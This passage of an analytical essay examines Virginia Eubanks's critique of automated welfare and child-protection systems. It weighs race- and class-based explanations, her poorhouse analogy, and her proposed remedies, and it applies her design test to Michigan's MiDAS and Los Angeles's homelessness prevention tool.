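One researcher did all the coding for the paper, and the experimental results from Los Angeles are still unpublished. The paper also attributes MiDAS to the pandemic, though Michigan launched it in 2013. Its ratings are too coarse to capture changes that matter to families. It rates the AFST as unchanged after nine years of outside pressure, although the county stopped predicting new reports in 2018 and later added a default for low scores. But the comparison between Los Angeles and Michigan still suggests a correction to Eubanks, since the danger seems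 to depend less on the prediction than on what the agency can do to someone because of it.

### Race and class

Eubanks sees fear and hatred of the poor as the root of the problem, and race as something politicians have used to build a stingy welfare system. She told Adler-Bell that Allegheny County's willingness to "oversample the poor" suggested that people accept unethical treatment of the poor. She said one "couldn't really fill in that blank with any other group".

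Dorothy Roberts, a scholar of law and sociology at the University of Pennsylvania, would probably give Black families a larger place in the argument. In *Torn Apart* (2022) she argues that child protection is "family policing", that it has long served to control Black families in particular, and that the country should abolish it rather than reform it. In a 2019 review of Eubanks's book, she linked the welfare systems it describes to the high-tech tools of criminal justice. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin makes race central to her account of technology more generally. Her *Race After Technology* (2019) uses the phrase "New Jim Code", after Michelle Alexander's *The New Jim Crow*, for tools that seem neutral but reproduce or deepen racial hierarchies.

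These explanations lead to different remedies. A secure income for everyone should greatly reduce the harm if poverty is the root cause, but if the root cause is racial control, agencies could go on investigating Black families who have enough money. Both explanations can also lead to different judgments from the usual measures of fairness. In Allegheny County, the racial gap among high-scoring families narrowed mainly because staff investigated more white families. This is progress on a measure of racial disparity, but Eubanks could object that more poor families faced investigation, and Roberts could object that the change spared few Black families.

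Researchers could partly separate the two explanations by comparing Black and white families with the same income. If the gap between them disappeared, class would explain most of it. Indiana fits Eubanks's account, since the damage was severe in counties that were about 93 percent white. Tushnet repeats the book's claim that automation there disproportionately drove Black people off cash aid, but the later comparison of counties found no clear effect of that kind. The large racial gap in reports in Allegheny County fits Roberts's account better, but the figure is not adjusted for income, so it does not show which explanation is right.

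Eubanks wants poor people to organise as a group and takes the civil rights movement as a model. Russell-Prywata points out that she says little about how forming an identity as a "poor American" differs from forming one as an African American. Russell-Prywata also notes that the decision-makers in the Indiana chapter are all men and the people in its stories almost all women, a pattern Eubanks does not discuss.

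### A poorhouse with good intentions

Eubanks writes in the book that the new tools "spring from punitive, moralistic views of poverty" and keep "a remarkable kinship" with poorhouses. But she also describes the designers in Los Angeles and Allegheny County as smart people who care about the families they serve. The writer Pamela McCorduck raised this difficulty in the online discussion. She thought the root of the problem was hostility to the poor, but said of Los Angeles that people "really wanted to be helpful".

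Eubanks answered that intent is "much less important than impact". She compared a neutral tool to a car without gears, which will crash on San Francisco's hills however kind its designer was. She uses "deep social programming" to mean the belief that poverty happens to a small and probably pathological minority. Officials who do not hold this belief can still inherit procedures based on it, such as making people prove they deserve help.

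This reply resolves the contradiction but requires stronger evidence. If impact matters most, the argument depends on the effects that evaluators measure, and the history of the poorhouse cannot outweigh a finding that a tool did not widen the racial gap. Eubanks's claim about where the tools come from is also doubtful for Allegheny County, where the model relies on public records largely because those are the ones the county has. This reliance can be unfair to poor families even if nobody involved judges them morally.

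The image is also exaggerated. Eubanks says that people entering a poorhouse had to give up the right to vote and to marry, and often their children, and that in some poorhouses up to 30 percent of inmates died each year. Among her three systems, only child protection can lead to a comparable loss. The comparison is stronger on deterrence, because Indiana's paperwork also kept help from some people who needed it, even if officials did not intend this.

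### What Eubanks would do instead

Readers often want Eubanks to give them a plan for better technology. She told Adler-Bell that her real answer is to "join in social movements, and end poverty everywhere, and forever". She wants "universal floors", support that people receive without passing a test of character. The book cautiously endorses a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but according to the study guide SuperSummary, she thinks most plans set the payment too low for families to become financially secure, even with low-wage work.

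Fourcade agrees with the logic of a basic income, because a programme that includes everyone doesn't need to sort people, but she notes that Eubanks doesn't discuss the taxes needed to pay for it. Giving $1,000 a month to roughly 265 million American adults, for example, would cost about $3.2 trillion a year before any savings or new taxes. Some sorting would also remain under a basic income. Child protection hotline staff would still have to decide which reports to investigate, though fewer reports might be about a lack of food.

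Eubanks hopes to build support by showing that most Americans experience poverty. By her figures, 51 percent spend some time in poverty during their working years, from age 20 to 64, and two-thirds use a means-tested programme. She praises the Poor People's Economic Human Rights Campaign, a successor to the movement that Martin Luther King announced in 1968. She also sees caseworkers as possible allies, and recalls a 1960s strike in which 8,000 New York City welfare workers demanded better treatment for recipients as well as themselves.

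Los Angeles offers some evidence for this approach. As Tushnet summarises the book, courts stopped the police from clearing homeless people off the streets, tent cities appeared where wealthier residents could see them, and this led officials to spend more. Data helped show where the need was. But many people who have been poor for a year may not think of themselves as poor, and Tushnet has "little faith" that anyone can correct the problems Eubanks identifies.

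In *A Hippocratic Oath for Data Science*, Eubanks (2018) drafted an oath for designers. They would promise to remove obstacles between people and resources, not to keep data just because they can, to put informed consent before convenience, and to design no system that "overturns an established legal right of the poor". The last promise is the easiest to check, and it would rule out MiDAS and Indiana's denial notices. The promise about consent is harder to apply, because the AFST and the data matching that enrols children for free lunches both search families' records without asking them.

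Eubanks herself called her oath for data scientists "a little bit silly". Mannell, Fordyce and Jethani (2023), in *Oaths and the ethics of automated data*, argue that such oaths are an individual answer to a systemic problem. Data scientists lack the clear professional identity that doctors have, so it is unclear who would punish a breach, and an oath might penalise employees more than the companies that profit. Mannell and colleagues still think oaths can help change the culture of the industry.

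### Two questions for two systems

Eubanks also gives designers a shorter test. She says they should not build a tool unless it increases poor people's self-determination and an agency could also use it on people who are not poor or working-class. The table applies the test to the two systems that Dedyaev contrasts.

| | MiDAS | Los Angeles homelessness prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Does it increase poor people's self-determination? | No. The state took wages and tax refunds from people it had wrongly accused. | Probably, if people are free to refuse the help. |
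| Could an agency use it on people who are not poor? | Yes for comparing wage records, probably not for the automatic penalties. | Yes for the offer of help, doubtful for the search of personal records. |

The first question, about self-determination, has a clear answer for MiDAS and a fairly clear one for Los Angeles. It is harder to answer when a tool affects people differently. A housing ranking increases the self-determination of someone who gets a flat, but does little for someone who has disclosed drug use and remains on the street.

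The answer to the second question depends on how one describes the system. Better-off people accept that tax authorities compare what employers and individuals report. They would be much less likely to accept a penalty of four times the disputed sum if they failed to reply within ten days. In Los Angeles, many well-off people would welcome an unexpected offer of help but might object if the county searched their medical records to decide whether to make one. Under Eubanks's strict rule, that objection would be enough to stop a programme that, on early evidence, seems to reduce homelessness.

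Tushnet doubts the second question for another reason. People with money already tolerate airport screening and tracking by companies, so their tolerance does not make a practice acceptable. She suggests asking instead whether wealthier people would expect to pay to avoid it, as they can with faster airport lanes. That question suits the AFST, since a family that pays for private treatment keeps the record of it out of the county's database.

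An agency could also pass the second question by extending surveillance to everyone. The AFST's developers once considered scoring every child at birth. That would treat families more equally than scoring only those who have been reported, but it would fail the first question because it would expose far more families to state scrutiny.
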